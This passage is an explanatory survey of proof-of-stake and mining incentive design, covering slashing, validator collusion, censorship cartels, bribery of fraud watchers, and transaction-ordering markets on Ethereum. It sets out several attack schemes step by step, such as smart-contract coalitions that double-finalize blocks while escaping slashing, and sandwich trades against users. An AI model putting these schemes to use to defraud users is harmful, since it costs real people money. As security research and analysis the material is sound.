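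Even these payments are at risk only for a limited time. If a rival finalized history appears long after the first, users can agree that the first is genuine, but they may not be able to tell if both appear almost together. Suppose users need an hour to be sure which came first, and exchanges and bridges never pay out more than $5 billion in an hour. An attack would then cost $11 billion to gain at most $5 billion. Recipients could protect themselves completely by waiting an hour after finality, provided that honest users do agree on which history came first.

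Ethereum destroys the money it confiscates. Polkadot, another proof-of-stake blockchain, has sent confiscated money to a permanent account on its ledger since March 2026, according to Polkadot's *offenses and slashes*. Deb and colleagues propose using such money to compensate insured users who lose money in an attack.

### Enrolling before breaking the rules

All these calculations assume that a validator loses its deposit once it signs two conflicting blocks. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) points out that proof of guilt does not ensure punishment, since dishonest validators with more than a third of the stake can keep the evidence out of the chain by refusing to vote for any block that contains it. But with only 34 of 100 votes, they cannot finalize other blocks alone, so they may also be unable to withdraw their deposits.

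Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, describe how a larger group could escape. The usual argument for slashing says that a validator cannot test whether others will join an attack without signing two conflicting blocks and incriminating itself. In their scheme, validators find out first, using a smart contract:

1. Each willing validator signs a statement of intent before a deadline. The statement is not a vote, so slashing does not apply.
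2. When the deadline passes, the contract adds up the voting power of everyone who registered.
3. If the total is too small, the contract cancels the attack and everyone continues to follow the rules.
4. If the total is large enough, the members finalize two conflicting blocks and spend the same coins on both branches.
5. They leave all evidence against one another out of both branches, but include their own withdrawal requests, and keep the branches running until they have their deposits back.

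The required total, called the monopoly threshold, is the smallest share of voting power with which any coalition can finalize two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the chain. On a ledger with a two-thirds quota, 67 of 100 validators have enough votes to do both without help. Just to finalize conflicting blocks, a coalition may need as few as 34 validators, if they can also deceive honest ones.

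Suppose each member has a $66,000 deposit and would gain $1 from a successful attack. If fewer than 67 validators are willing to take part, the contract cancels the attack and nobody gains or loses money. If at least 67 are willing, each member gains $1 and recovers its deposit. The scheme is a Nash equilibrium for any positive gain because the deposit is never at risk. Validators don't need to know in advance how many others are willing.

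If enough other validators register, a validator who doesn't earns nothing, so registering is strictly better. If nobody else registers, registering earns nothing either, so universal honesty is also an equilibrium. That equilibrium is fragile because the model assumes that registering is free.

A larger finder's fee might tempt a member to betray the rest. Chung and Liu-Zhang counter this by making each member leave a separate deposit with the contract. If any member is slashed, the contract destroys every deposit it still holds. If no one is slashed, members get their deposits back after proving that they signed both blocks. A member cannot profit from betrayal if their deposit is at least as large as the total rewards they could collect by reporting everyone else.

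Meeting that condition becomes expensive when there are many validators. If the reward is 1% of each confiscated stake and there are 100 equal validators, each would need an extra deposit worth 99% of its stake. With 1,000 validators, the deposit would be almost ten times the stake. Smaller deposits might be enough in practice, since one informer is unlikely to collect every reward, but the proof does not cover them. Large rewards for informers could make this version of the attack harder to finance.

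Ethereum could try to punish validators for registering, but in another version of the scheme they register through anonymous accounts. Nobody could then tell an honest validator from one that had secretly registered, so a rule against suspected members would also punish innocent ones. To stop one validator from posing as many, the contract requires a deposit of at least twice the expected gain for each account and refunds only one account per validator.

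### How far the escape route goes

Chung and Liu-Zhang acknowledge three limits of their scheme and do not present it as ready to use. The most important limit is the size of the coalition. Below the monopoly threshold, members cannot be sure of blocking the penalty, and the protocol of Budish and colleagues can punish attackers who hold less than two thirds of the stake. Automatic punishment can therefore raise the share needed to attack with impunity from one third to two thirds. But a larger deposit does not help against a coalition above that threshold, because its members can block the confiscation whatever the deposit's size.

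The model also leaves out any fall in the coin's price. If the attack cut the price by 10%, a validator that recovered its $66,000 deposit would still lose $6,600 in value, against a gain of $1. It would refuse if it knew that its refusal would stop the attack. But if 80 of the 100 validators had already registered, its refusal would change nothing, and it would be $1 better off accepting.

Finally, the model leaves out enforcement from outside the protocol. Everyone can see the two conflicting signed blocks, and users could move to a new chain on which the attackers lose their deposits. With the four-month withdrawal delay proposed for Casper, the attackers would have to keep the evidence out of both branches for four months while exchanges and users decided what to do. In the model, they can withdraw at the end of a period in which the set of validators stays fixed. A long delay makes escape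 much harder, but only if people outside the protocol use the time to act.

Courts can seize a borrower's collateral because the borrower does not control the court, but in slashing, a large enough group of validators accused of a fault controls the enforcement of its own punishment. Within the protocol, this contradicts the premise that no coalition able to block a penalty gains by doing so.

### What slashing catches in practice

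Slashing remains useful against smaller coalitions and careless operators. AMBCrypto reported that fewer than 500 of 1.2 million Ethereum validators had been slashed between 2020 and September 2025. Nearly all the known cases were accidents. According to eth2book, operators typically ran the same validator's keys on two machines, perhaps as a backup. It mentions one exception, a proposer who attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialist builders to proposers.

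The larger incidents also came from operators' mistakes:

| Operator or date | Validators slashed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staked | 75 | A bug introduced while trying to improve efficiency |
| RockLogic | 11 | Duplicate keys |
| September 10, 2025 | 39 | Maintenance at one staking provider and a duplicate setup after a move from another |

Everstake's *What Validators Do to Prevent Slashing in Ethereum* describes the first two cases and puts the losses at 18 ether for Staked and about 11 for RockLogic. cryptonewz (2025) gives the count and causes for the third. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counts 40 validators, one more than cryptonewz, and reports that one of them lost 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the incident to operator error rather than faulty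 Ethereum software.

These penalties give operators a reason to keep their keys on one machine, which prevents accidental double votes. They provide little evidence about whether slashing deters attacks, because would-be attackers may have feared for their deposits or may never have had enough votes to try. *The case against slashing?*, a reply to Kannan and Deb, notes that many, perhaps most, ledgers with similar voting systems run without slashing.

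## Collusion without a briber, and rewards for exposing it

Validators cannot be slashed for ignoring someone else's block, and both miners and validators can have reasons to ignore one even if nobody pays them.

### A threat from a minority

Permanently censoring Alice's payment requires a majority of the hashpower. A forum post, *Feather-fork*, described a threat that a miner with far less than half can make. The miner announces that it will try to replace any block containing Alice's payment, but will give up if the rest of the network gets too far ahead.

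In *Game Theory & Network Attacks*, Fang and Hayes (2017) analyzed the case in which the miner gives up as soon as someone else adds one more block. To succeed, it must find the next two blocks, one to draw level and one to get ahead. With a share *q* of the hashpower, its chance is *q*². Another miner who includes Alice's payment can therefore expect (1 − *q*²) of a block reward plus her fee. Leaving the payment out earns the full reward, so including it pays only if the fee is greater than *q*² of a reward.

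With 20% of the hashpower, the chance of replacing the block is 4%. At today's reward of 3.125 bitcoins, Alice would have to offer at least 0.125 bitcoins, or $12,500 at a price of $100,000 per bitcoin. If fees normally equal 2% of the new coins in a block, that is twice the total fees in a typical block.

Carrying out the threat would cost the threatening miner more than it would cost the target. There is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that the threatening miner finds one replacement block and then loses the race, so its average loss is 0.5 bitcoins. The miner who included Alice's payment loses only 0.125 bitcoins on average. Even a threatening miner who never gave up would succeed only about 6% of the time. But if other miners believe the threat, the threatening miner loses nothing by making it.

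Alice can also wait for a miner who ignores the threat. If such miners have 5% of the hashpower, they find a block every 3 hours and 20 minutes on average, and each block survives 96% of the time. One feather-forking miner can therefore delay a payment but probably not stop it. The threat grows if others join in, because the chance of success rises with the square of the attackers' combined share. Two miners with 20% each would succeed 16% of the time.

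### A noticeboard for censors

Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, describe how a group could shut out other miners or validators altogether and divide their rewards. The group needs only a public noticeboard, such as a smart contract:

1. One validator posts the contract and declares its voting power.
2. Others who want to take part add their names and voting power.
3. The contract closes once the members have enough power to run the ledger alone and the number left outside is small enough to pass for ordinary network trouble. If too few sign up before the deadline, nothing happens.
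4. At an agreed signal, members start to ignore all messages from everyone else.

Suppose there are 100 validators with equal power, and people would notice if ten or more disappeared, so the contract admits 91. Each member's share of the rewards rises from 1/100 to 1/91, a gain of about 10%, and the other nine get nothing. A validator who expects the others to sign up does best by signing up too, because staying out guarantees exclusion. Members have no reason to lie about their power, since the ledger pays them according to their actual power, and exaggerating the total could start an attack too weak to succeed.

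On average, however, the validators in this example gain nothing. If all 100 try to join in random order, each has a 91% chance of a place worth 1/91 of the rewards, so its expected share is still 1/100. Only the validator who posts the contract is sure to benefit, because its place is guaranteed. Yeo and Zhang call this a tragedy of the commons, because everyone joins for fear of exclusion and the ledger becomes less secure.

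The contract is public evidence of the plot, but a coalition this large can block any penalty, just as it can block slashing. It could also rebuild the chain from a point before the contract appeared. Yeo and Zhang suggest that opponents could post several rival contracts at once, so that volunteers split between them and none attracts enough power, but this defence fails if everyone expects the first contract to win.

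The model fits mining better than Ethereum. Once the difficulty of Bitcoin's puzzle adjusts to the loss of hashpower, a cartel finds the blocks that outsiders would have found. On Ethereum, ignoring a validator's block leaves its slot empty. The next proposer can collect the fees from waiting payments, but nobody receives the rewards that the excluded validators would have earned by voting.

No one has observed such an attack. Yeo and Zhang think the most likely reason is that small exclusions are undetectable. This is hard to test because a successful attack would look like a slow network. Their other explanations include irrational validators, whose false declarations would make the total untrustworthy, and the risk that investigators could identify whoever posted the contract.

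### Why large validators might refuse

In Yeo and Zhang's model, the contract keeps the attack too small for anyone to notice. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) examines how this limit affects validators of different sizes.

Suppose one validator has 30% of the voting power and 70 small ones have 1% each. To avoid detection, the coalition has to include 61 of the 71 validators. If they sign up in random order, the large validator has an 86% chance of getting in. It would then hold 30 of the coalition's 90 percentage points of voting power and collect a third of the rewards, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. If it signs up too late, it loses its entire 30% share of the rewards. On average, it gets 28.6% of the rewards, less than the 30% it would get without the attack, and the small validators gain the difference.

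A smaller coalition reverses the result. If the contract closed as soon as its members had half the power, the large validator could collect as much as 60% of the rewards when it got in, but it would receive about 37% on average.

Jiang and colleagues simulated random sign-up orders using stake data from Ethereum and Solana, another proof-of-stake blockchain. They assumed that half the voting power is enough to run the ledger:

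| | Ethereum | Solana |
|---|---|---|
| Validators in the simulation, after grouping on Ethereum | 10,040 | 1,397 |
| Coalition size above which large validators lose | 5,781 (58%) | 425 (30%) |

To keep the coalition below these sizes, attackers would have to exclude at least 42% of validators on Ethereum or 70% on Solana. Excluding that many would be too conspicuous to pass for network trouble, so any attack small enough to go unnoticed would leave the large validators worse off.

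But these figures compare joining the attack with no attack taking place. If the others attack anyway, a large validator that refuses is left out of the coalition and earns nothing. Its refusal therefore protects the ledger only if the attack needs its votes. In the Ethereum calculation, two large validators together hold about 31% of the stake, but 7,232 of the smaller ones could reach half without either. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that large validators might secure a place at the front of the queue through bribes or other arrangements, which would remove their reason to refuse.

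### Agreements made on another blockchain

Colluders can also put their contract on a separate blockchain, where the target's users have no control over it. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a scheme. An organizer deposits a sum for the members to share if the attack succeeds. As in Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme, members put down deposits against betrayal and follow the rules until enough have joined, in this case a majority. The contract then requires them to reverse the organizer's payment.

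The organizer is a kind of briber, but pays the members out of the money they help steal. In the model, joining carries no risk, and once everyone has joined, anyone who leaves is strictly worse off.

The contract works only if it can track what is happening on the target blockchain and nobody can corrupt the people who run the second blockchain. Zhang and colleagues assume that both conditions hold. They suggest that the second blockchain could have a fixed membership in which fewer than a third misbehave, whatever the profit, so the colluders would depend on honest members to enforce their agreement.

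Zhang and colleagues knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered such an attack. They suggest that participants may be altruistic or fear a fall in the coin's price, or that the attack may be too hard to coordinate. They conclude that a blockchain can't rely on the profit motive alone, and that some participants must be willing to stay honest at a loss or must fear prosecution.

### Why so few people check

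Outsiders can respond to collusion only if someone detects it. Checking other people's work takes time and computing power, and checkers gain from it only when there is a fault to find. If cheating is rare, each checker is tempted to leave the job to the others. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, and it is the second-order free-rider problem applied to detection.

The dilemma affects optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and post only the results to it. A result stands unless someone proves it wrong before a deadline. *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) analyses the game between the operator who posts results and the validators who can check them.

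Suppose the operator has a $10,000 deposit, and half of it goes to whoever proves a fraud. The operator can earn $100 honestly or $90,000 by posting a false result. Validators share $100 for each result that stands, a check costs $49, and there is no fine for missing a fraud. Liu and Zeng's formulas then give:

| | One validator | Two validators who behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operator cheats | 1.0% | 1.5% |
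| Chance that each validator checks | 90% | 68% |
| Chance that nobody checks | 10% | 10% |
| Average loss per result | $91 | $136 |

Cheating never disappears in this model. If validators always checked, the operator would stop cheating and checking would be a waste of money, but if they then stopped checking, the operator could cheat safely. Adding a second validator makes cheating more common. Each validator relies partly on the other, so the chance that at least one of them checks stays the same. They also have to split the reward if both catch the fraud, so checking is only worthwhile when cheating is more frequent. In another equilibrium, one of the two never checks.

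*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) finds a similar problem in blockchains whose validators vote to approve blocks. Its model includes rational, altruistic and Byzantine validators. Under the standard rules, the only outcome that is stable across a wide range of mixtures of these types is for rational validators to approve blocks without checking them.

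Two changes restore honest checking. The first is to fine validators when others observe them breaking the rules. This makes honest checking an equilibrium, but the equilibrium may fail if the numbers of rational and Byzantine validators change more than slightly. The second is to add deliberate errors as traps, so that validators who approve everything are regularly caught. With both, honest checking is stable as long as the numbers of rational and Byzantine validators stay below set limits.

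Traps work because they make faults common enough to be worth looking for. If a check costs one cent and one block in a thousand is a trap, any fine above $10 makes checking worthwhile, even if nobody attempts a real fraud. Traps also help show who would punish cheats, which is otherwise impossible to tell when nobody cheats. But validators must not be able to warn one another about the traps.

### Paying watchers to stay silent

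A watcher who finds a fraud might take money to keep quiet. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2026) calculates how much it would cost to silence every watcher. Suppose 100 watchers can each raise an alarm, and each one who stays silent loses $1,000 if someone else raises it.

In a simple scheme, the watchers who raise the alarm share a fixed reward of $1,000, and the contract destroys the fines. A watcher can gain at most $1,000 by raising the alarm and lose at most $1,000 by staying silent, so a bribe of just over $2,000 is always enough to buy their silence. Bribing all 100 watchers costs about $200,000.

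If the fines go to whoever raised the alarm, a watcher who does so alone collects $99,000 from the other 99. The briber has to match that sum for each of the 100 watchers, which costs $9.9 million. With *n* watchers and a fine of *λ* each, the cost is *λn*(*n* − 1), so doubling the number of watchers roughly quadruples it. If the briber stands to gain less than this, bribery loses money on average, although all the watchers may occasionally stay silent.

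The calculation assumes that watchers decide without knowing each other's choices. Encrypting their decisions is not enough, because a watcher could sell the briber proof of its choice, which would make the others cheaper to bribe. Mouallem and Eyal propose special hardware that keeps each decision secret, even from the briber, until the deadline passes.

Watchers could instead take turns, with the first to raise the alarm collecting the fines of everyone who had stayed silent before them. This needs no secrecy, but it takes longer and halves the cost of silencing everyone to $4.95 million. Delaying the alarm by ten turns would cost a briber about $50,000.

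These costs also depend on the watchers being independent. If ten owners each ran ten of the 100 watchers, an owner could collect at most $90,000 from the others, and silencing all ten owners would cost only $900,000. Mouallem and Eyal also assume that the blockchain records every alarm in time. Validators who are at fault may be able to keep the alarm off the blockchain.

### Turning colluders against one another

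Some kinds of collusion leave no evidence for an outsider to find. Several designs would keep payments encrypted until validators had fixed their order, so that nobody could trade ahead of them. Threshold cryptography makes this possible by dividing the key among a committee, so that, for example, 67 of 100 members can decrypt a payment but a smaller group cannot. *Mempool Privacy* (2023) points out that members could secretly decrypt payments early. Unlike signing two blocks, this leaves no evidence for slashing.

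Even with proof, deterring a leak can require a large penalty. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) calculates how much a coalition must stand to lose if a single leak also lets a buyer read every later secret. If each round of secrets is worth *v*, and money one round from now is worth a fraction *δ* of money today, the penalty must be at least *v*/(1 − *δ*). For secrets worth $1,000 a round and a *δ* of 0.99, that is $100,000, compared with $1,000 if the leak exposed only one round.

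One remedy is to make leaking a secret produce evidence of the leak. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues designed such a system in 2024 for people who each hold a share of a secret. If they reconstruct the secret illegally, at least one of them obtains a proof that a smart contract can use to fine another, even if they used cryptography to calculate the secret jointly without revealing their shares to one another. According to a June notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), the guarantee holds as long as there is no large coalition whose members trust one another.

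*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general case, in which a colluder can publish cryptographic proof against the others. IACR's summary lists secret sharing, generating public random numbers and anonymous credentials among the uses. The paper also introduces "smart collusion", in which colluders have their own tools that resemble smart contracts.

A cartel with such tools can make betrayal expensive. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) considers watchers of a rollup who agree to skip the work but still collect payment. Each puts down a deposit that they lose if they betray the others, so a reward for informing must cover the deposit as well as the lost profit. If the deposit is $10,000 and a member's share of the profit is $500, the reward has to exceed $10,500. The cartel can respond by demanding larger deposits.

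A coalition can also punish members who inform on it. Reynouard and colleagues find that paying part of the fine to the accuser can break up a coalition that meets only once. If the members expect to meet again, they can refuse to readmit an informer, and the lost future profits may outweigh the reward. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which deals with collusion among robots, proposes that informers report through anonymous addresses. A smart contract holds the reward and pays it out automatically, but only after someone has confirmed the collusion.

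### When people know that the punisher is paid

All these schemes assume that paying people to expose or punish cheats will reduce cheating. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested a similar assumption on human volunteers and found the opposite.

In the first experiment, 950 people each received $20 and chose whether to keep it or split it equally with a second player. Some faced a third player who could take $5 or $10 from them whether they kept the money or split it. In some groups, participants knew that the third player would receive a bonus for taking money from them.

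| Punisher | Second player's average earnings | Share who split the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.84 | 58% |
| Unpaid | $5.93 | 59% |
| Paid | $4.87 | 49% |

Sharing fell in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had been fined. In a second experiment, with 668 people and 12 rounds, punishers who received a five-cent bonus fined selfish players 72% of the time, compared with 51% without the bonus. But they also fined 23% of players who had shared, compared with 8% without it.

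Alam and Rai argue that payment obscures what people usually learn from punishment. Players can't tell whether a paid punisher cares about fairness, so they don't trust that sharing will keep them safe. In a third experiment, with 994 people, the punisher was a program that always fined selfish players and no one else. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but players who thought the punisher was paid continued to share less.

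The fourth experiment most closely resembles slashing. Half of its 1,011 participants learned that the punisher could fine them only if they kept all the money. Under this rule, paying the punisher no longer reduced sharing. A proposer who earns a reward for reporting double votes is similarly restricted, because the code rejects reports against a validator who signed only once. The harmful effect seems more likely where someone has to use judgement, such as when a committee decides whether an alarm was justified.

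Software that maximizes profit would respond to the size and likelihood of a fine, regardless of who benefits from it, but people choose the software and decide whether to run it honestly. When Alam and Rai asked 403 people about the purpose of the game, 72% of those who imagined a paid punisher thought the purpose was to maximize earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. If rewards for reporting changed validators' attitudes in the same way, fewer might refuse bribes on principle. This is speculative, since the participants were Americans recruited online, and people who run validators may already think of validating as a business.

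## Extractable value: the market for ordering transactions

Most Ethereum validators sell the right to choose and order the transactions in a block. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV, then short for "miner extractable value", for the profit that this control makes possible.

### A sandwich trade

Much of this value comes from exchanges that run as smart contracts. One common type holds reserves of two coins and trades with anyone, setting its prices so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. Each purchase of a coin therefore raises its price for the next buyer.

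Suppose the contract holds 1,000 ether and $2 million in a dollar-backed coin, which puts the price of ether at about $2,000. Alice spends $100,000. The contract now has $2.1 million, so it keeps 2 billion ÷ 2.1 million = 952.38 ether and gives Alice the other 47.62. But if a bot sees her order in advance, it can buy just before her and sell just after:

| Step | Dollars in the contract | Ether in the contract | Result |
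|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Bot spends $100,000 | 2,100,000 | 952.38 | Bot gets 47.62 ether |
| Alice spends $100,000 | 2,200,000 | 909.09 | Alice gets 43.29 ether |
| Bot sells its ether | 2,090,498 | 956.71 | Bot gets $109,502 |

Before fees, the bot makes $9,502, and Alice gets 4.33 ether less than she would have without it. She can limit the loss by setting a minimum amount to accept. If she sets it at 47 ether, the bot can spend only about $13,450 ahead of her, and its profit falls to about $1,360. But a tight limit also makes her trade fail when ordinary trading moves the price against her.

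Some extraction has no such victim. A bot that buys ether on one exchange and sells it at a higher price on another brings the two prices closer together. Both kinds of bot need their transactions to come before a rival's.

### How bidding for position began

In November 2018, a trader on a small exchange offered ten times the market price for a token, probably because of a typing error. Daian and colleagues recorded two bots competing to accept the offer, which was worth 0.79 ether, or $267. Miners normally put the transactions with the highest fees first, so each bot kept resending its trade with a higher fee. One sent 42 versions in 13.4 seconds, and the other sent 43 in 12.1 seconds. The winning version, sent after about five seconds, paid a fee of 0.015 ether. The losing bot's trade failed but still entered the block, which cost the bot about 0.0045 ether.

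Over time, the bots began to raise their bids slowly. By early 2019, many were taking turns to bid, each time raising the fee by 12.5%, the smallest increase that one common client allowed. Daian and colleagues show that this can be a Nash equilibrium for two bots if each threatens to bid away the whole profit when the other raises too fast. The bots could therefore cooperate at the miners' expense without communicating. They found no sign that bots had private deals with particular miners, although such deals would have been profitable.

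### When a rich block is worth rewriting

High profits from ordering transactions give miners a reason to replace one another's blocks. In one block in early 2019, a bot made 101.6 ether from a pricing error on an exchange, while the reward for mining the block was 3 ether. Another miner could have tried to replace the block and make the trade itself.

Suppose a miner with 10% of the hashpower tries this and gives up as soon as anyone else adds a block. As with feather-forking, it must find the next two blocks, and it has a 1% chance of doing so. Success would bring 101.6 ether plus two block rewards, so the attempt is worth about 1.08 ether on average. Following the rules over the same period would earn about 0.33 ether. On these assumptions, the attempt is more profitable on average for any miner with more than about 3% of the hashpower. The attacker can improve its odds by undercutting,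 which means leaving some fees unclaimed so that other miners prefer to build on its branch.

A "time-bandit" attack rewrites blocks further back in the chain. In Daian and colleagues' example, a token's price has risen from $1 to $3, and people bought $1 million worth at the old price during the past day. An attacker who rewrites that day's blocks can become the buyer in every trade, for a gain of $2 million. In March 2019, a website that tracked rental prices estimated that a day's majority attack on Ethereum would cost $1.78 million. The attacker would make a profit of $220,000 if they could rent that much hashpower and then sell the tokens for $3.

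Ethereum's finality now deters a full day's rewrite, but not the replacement of the most recent blocks.

### From searcher to proposer

Bots no longer have to bid against each other in public. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From PBS to ePBS*, and mike (2026), in *ePBS, distilled*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describe the market that replaced those contests. Software called MEV-Boost connects proposers to it:

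1. **Searchers** run bots that look for profitable trades. A searcher who finds Alice's order sends a builder a bundle containing its own purchase, Alice's order and its own sale, and offers a payment.
2. **Builders** combine bundles with other transactions into complete blocks. They send the blocks to relays with bids for the slot, and may update their bids thousands of times in 12 seconds.
3. **Relays** hold the blocks and let everyone see the highest bid. They don't show the proposer what is in the blocks.
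4. **The proposer** asks its relays for the best bid and signs it without seeing the transactions.
5. The relay publishes the block, and other validators vote on it. The block's last transaction usually pays the proposer.

The relay exists because the proposer and the builder can cheat each other. A proposer that saw the bundles could copy them and keep the profit. A builder that revealed nothing until the proposer had signed might never deliver the block or pay. Once the proposer has signed, slashing discourages it from switching to another block.

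The auction lets someone with a single validator earn about as much from a slot as a large trading firm would. Proposers can often get a higher bid by waiting, but a block published late may miss the votes it needs.

### Revenue and concentration

Nearly all Ethereum blocks now come from this market. ethPandaOps' *When Self-Built Blocks Arrive* (2026) counted 222,430 blocks in May 2026, and relays delivered 93.3% of them. *The 6.99% without PBS* found almost the same share in a sample of 8.86 million blocks, although more than 98% of proposers had registered with relays. Many proposers set a minimum bid and build the block themselves if no offer reaches it.

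According to mike's figures, proposers received about 40,600 ether for their blocks in roughly the first half of 2026, or $84 million at the November price. The highest-paying 0.1% of slots accounted for a quarter of that total. The richest slot paid 568 ether, or about $1.2 million, while the bottom 90% paid an average of about $23 each. Nobody needs to bribe validators to remove a $23 block, but $330 in bribes is tiny compared with the payments for the richest blocks.

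*The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) estimates that builders have kept $404 million of the value since the start of 2024, while validators received $1.36 billion. Builders later refund some of their share to searchers and other customers, so it isn't all profit. Greenfield, the investment firm that published the study, has a stake in the parent company of Titan, the largest builder.

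Two snapshots, each covering about a day, show how few builders there are. The June figures come from Rated's *PBS Landscape* and the August ones from MEV Watch, which tracks relays and builders:

| Builder | June 2026 | Late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| BuilderNet | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Quasar | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| All three | 96.0% | 86.1% |

Relaying is also concentrated. In the August snapshot, bloXroute's two relays made 36.4% of deliveries, Ultra Sound 28.7% and Titan's own relay 24.1%. Several relays can deliver the same block, so these figures are not shares of blocks.

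Rosenmayr and Samadi found that Titan built about half of all blocks but kept 80–85% of what builders earned. Titan gets many valuable transactions that no other builder sees, an arrangement called exclusive order flow. If Titan can build a block worth 1 ether and its best rival can manage only 0.55, Titan wins by bidding just over 0.55 and keeps almost 0.45, or about 82 cents for every dollar it pays the proposer. In practice, Titan keeps more than 80 cents per dollar paid, compared with about 20 cents for most other builders.

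Five of the seven largest payers of priority fees seem to send their transactions to a single builder, and four of the five use Titan. These deals reinforce one another, because customers prefer a builder that wins often. Builders have therefore bid more than their blocks were worth to gain market share. Around September 2025, they lost money on 70–82% of blocks. Titan used to overbid heavily but has since stopped.

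An attempt to make the market less concentrated may have strengthened Titan. In 2025, its main rival, beaverbuild, joined BuilderNet, whose operators share order flow inside secure hardware. Much of beaverbuild's exclusive order flow later went to Titan. Rosenmayr and Samadi suggest that BuilderNet was slower and could not offer the same custom services.

A handful of companies decide what most blocks contain, however many independent validators sign them. That counts against the premise that enforcers decide independently, at least when choosing and ordering transactions. Titan builds half of the blocks, but this isn't a 51% attack because builders have no votes. Titan can't reverse a block or keep Alice's payment out once someone else wins a slot.

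### Is a payment for position a bribe?

The answer depends on whether the seller has to break the protocol to earn the money. Payments for different favours on Ethereum compare as follows:

| What the buyer pays for | Does the seller break the protocol? | Automatic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in a block | No; fees exist for this purpose | None |
| A position within a block | No; any order is valid | None |
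| Leaving a transaction out of one block | No; proposers choose what to include | None |
| Voting against every block that contains a transaction | Yes; validators should vote for the head of the heaviest chain | None |
| Replacing a recent block | Yes, if validators vote against the head they see | None for the votes alone |
| Replacing a finalized block | Yes | Slashing |

By this test, paying for a position is not a bribe. But Ethereum's rules leave the order open largely because nodes receive transactions at different times and have no common record of which came first, so an order the rules allow can still be unfair. Daian and colleagues note that trading ahead of customers is often illegal in regulated markets, where brokers have privileged access to customers' orders. An Ethereum proposer who signs a block without seeing it has promised Alice nothing and is more like an auctioneer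 than like her broker.

A recent case on Solana looks more like bribery. Wise (2026), in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*, reports allegations by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs that validators sell early access to trades that users send them for inclusion in blocks. The buyers can then trade against those users. Prices reportedly start at 10 SOL, or about $1,000, a month. A validator can sell this access while producing valid blocks and casting honest votes, so a penalty for contradictory signatures would not catch it.

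A builder can also pay for exclusion through the ordinary auction. To keep Alice's payment out of a block, it only has to outbid the other builders for that slot. The proposer signs the block without knowing that anything is missing, so it can sell Alice's exclusion unintentionally. Some relays openly filter out payments involving sanctioned addresses.

A validator could build its own blocks instead of selling the right to build them. With 32 ether at stake, it proposes about two blocks a year, and the right to build each one sells for about 0.03 ether on average. By refusing to sell, it would lose part of that income and protect only the users whose trades landed in those two blocks. As with turning down a bribe, it would bear the cost alone while other validators continued to sell.

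### Writing the auction into the protocol

MEV-Boost is optional software that runs alongside Ethereum, and the protocol has no control over its relays. D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7732*, proposed moving the exchange between proposer and builder into the protocol itself. The design, called enshrined proposer-builder separation, is part of Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade. It works as follows:

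1. **Deposit.** A builder registers with at least 1 ether. The deposit gives it no votes.
2. **Commitment.** The builder signs a bid that states its payment and contains a fingerprint of the block's contents. It can't substitute other contents later.
3. **Selection.** At the start of the slot, the proposer publishes a small block containing the winning bid but no transactions. Validators vote on it three seconds later.
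4. **Delivery.** The builder watches the votes and has to publish the transactions by the sixth second.
5. **Checking.** By the ninth second, a random committee of 512 validators votes on whether the contents arrived on time. The members don't check that the transactions are valid. The next proposer does that before building on the block.
6. **Payment.** The protocol takes the bid from the builder's deposit if the contents enter the chain. It also does so if they never arrive, provided that the proposer's block received votes from at least 60% of the slot's stake.

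The last rule protects the proposer from a builder that fails to deliver. The builder is also protected, because it can withhold the block's contents and owe nothing if the proposer publishes so late that few validators vote for the block.

D'Amato and colleagues calculate that an attacker with 35% of all stake would have to wait 205,000 years on average to get a majority on the committee. That estimate does not account for bribes to other members, whom the protocol assigns in advance. Members who vote both ways face no penalty, although their two signatures would prove they had done so. A builder who could divide the network might need only one such member to make some nodes accept the contents while others reject them. The designers considered slashing for this but left it out to keep the system simple, partly because the attack would cost the builder money.

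Glamsterdam reached the Sepolia test network on October 6, 2026. On November 26, developers scheduled its activation on a second test network, Hoodi, for December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). In early December, Chowdhary (2026) reported the same date in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*. Developers had not yet scheduled the upgrade for Ethereum's main network.

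### What the new auction leaves open

The upgrade removes the need to trust a relay, but relays may well remain in use because they also collect bids from many builders, which saves proposers from dealing with each one. mike expects relays to register as builders and keep operating. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem* likewise accepts that no design can completely remove the incentive to use relays, but still supports the upgrade.

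Payments may also continue to depend on trust. A builder needs more than 500 ether on deposit to bid 500 ether under the protocol's guarantee, and slots that valuable are rare. Builders can instead promise an ordinary transfer, which the protocol does not enforce. mike expects most builders to prefer this and proposers to accept it from a few established builders. The deposit is another burden for newcomers, and Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* argues that it adds friction to an already highly centralized market.

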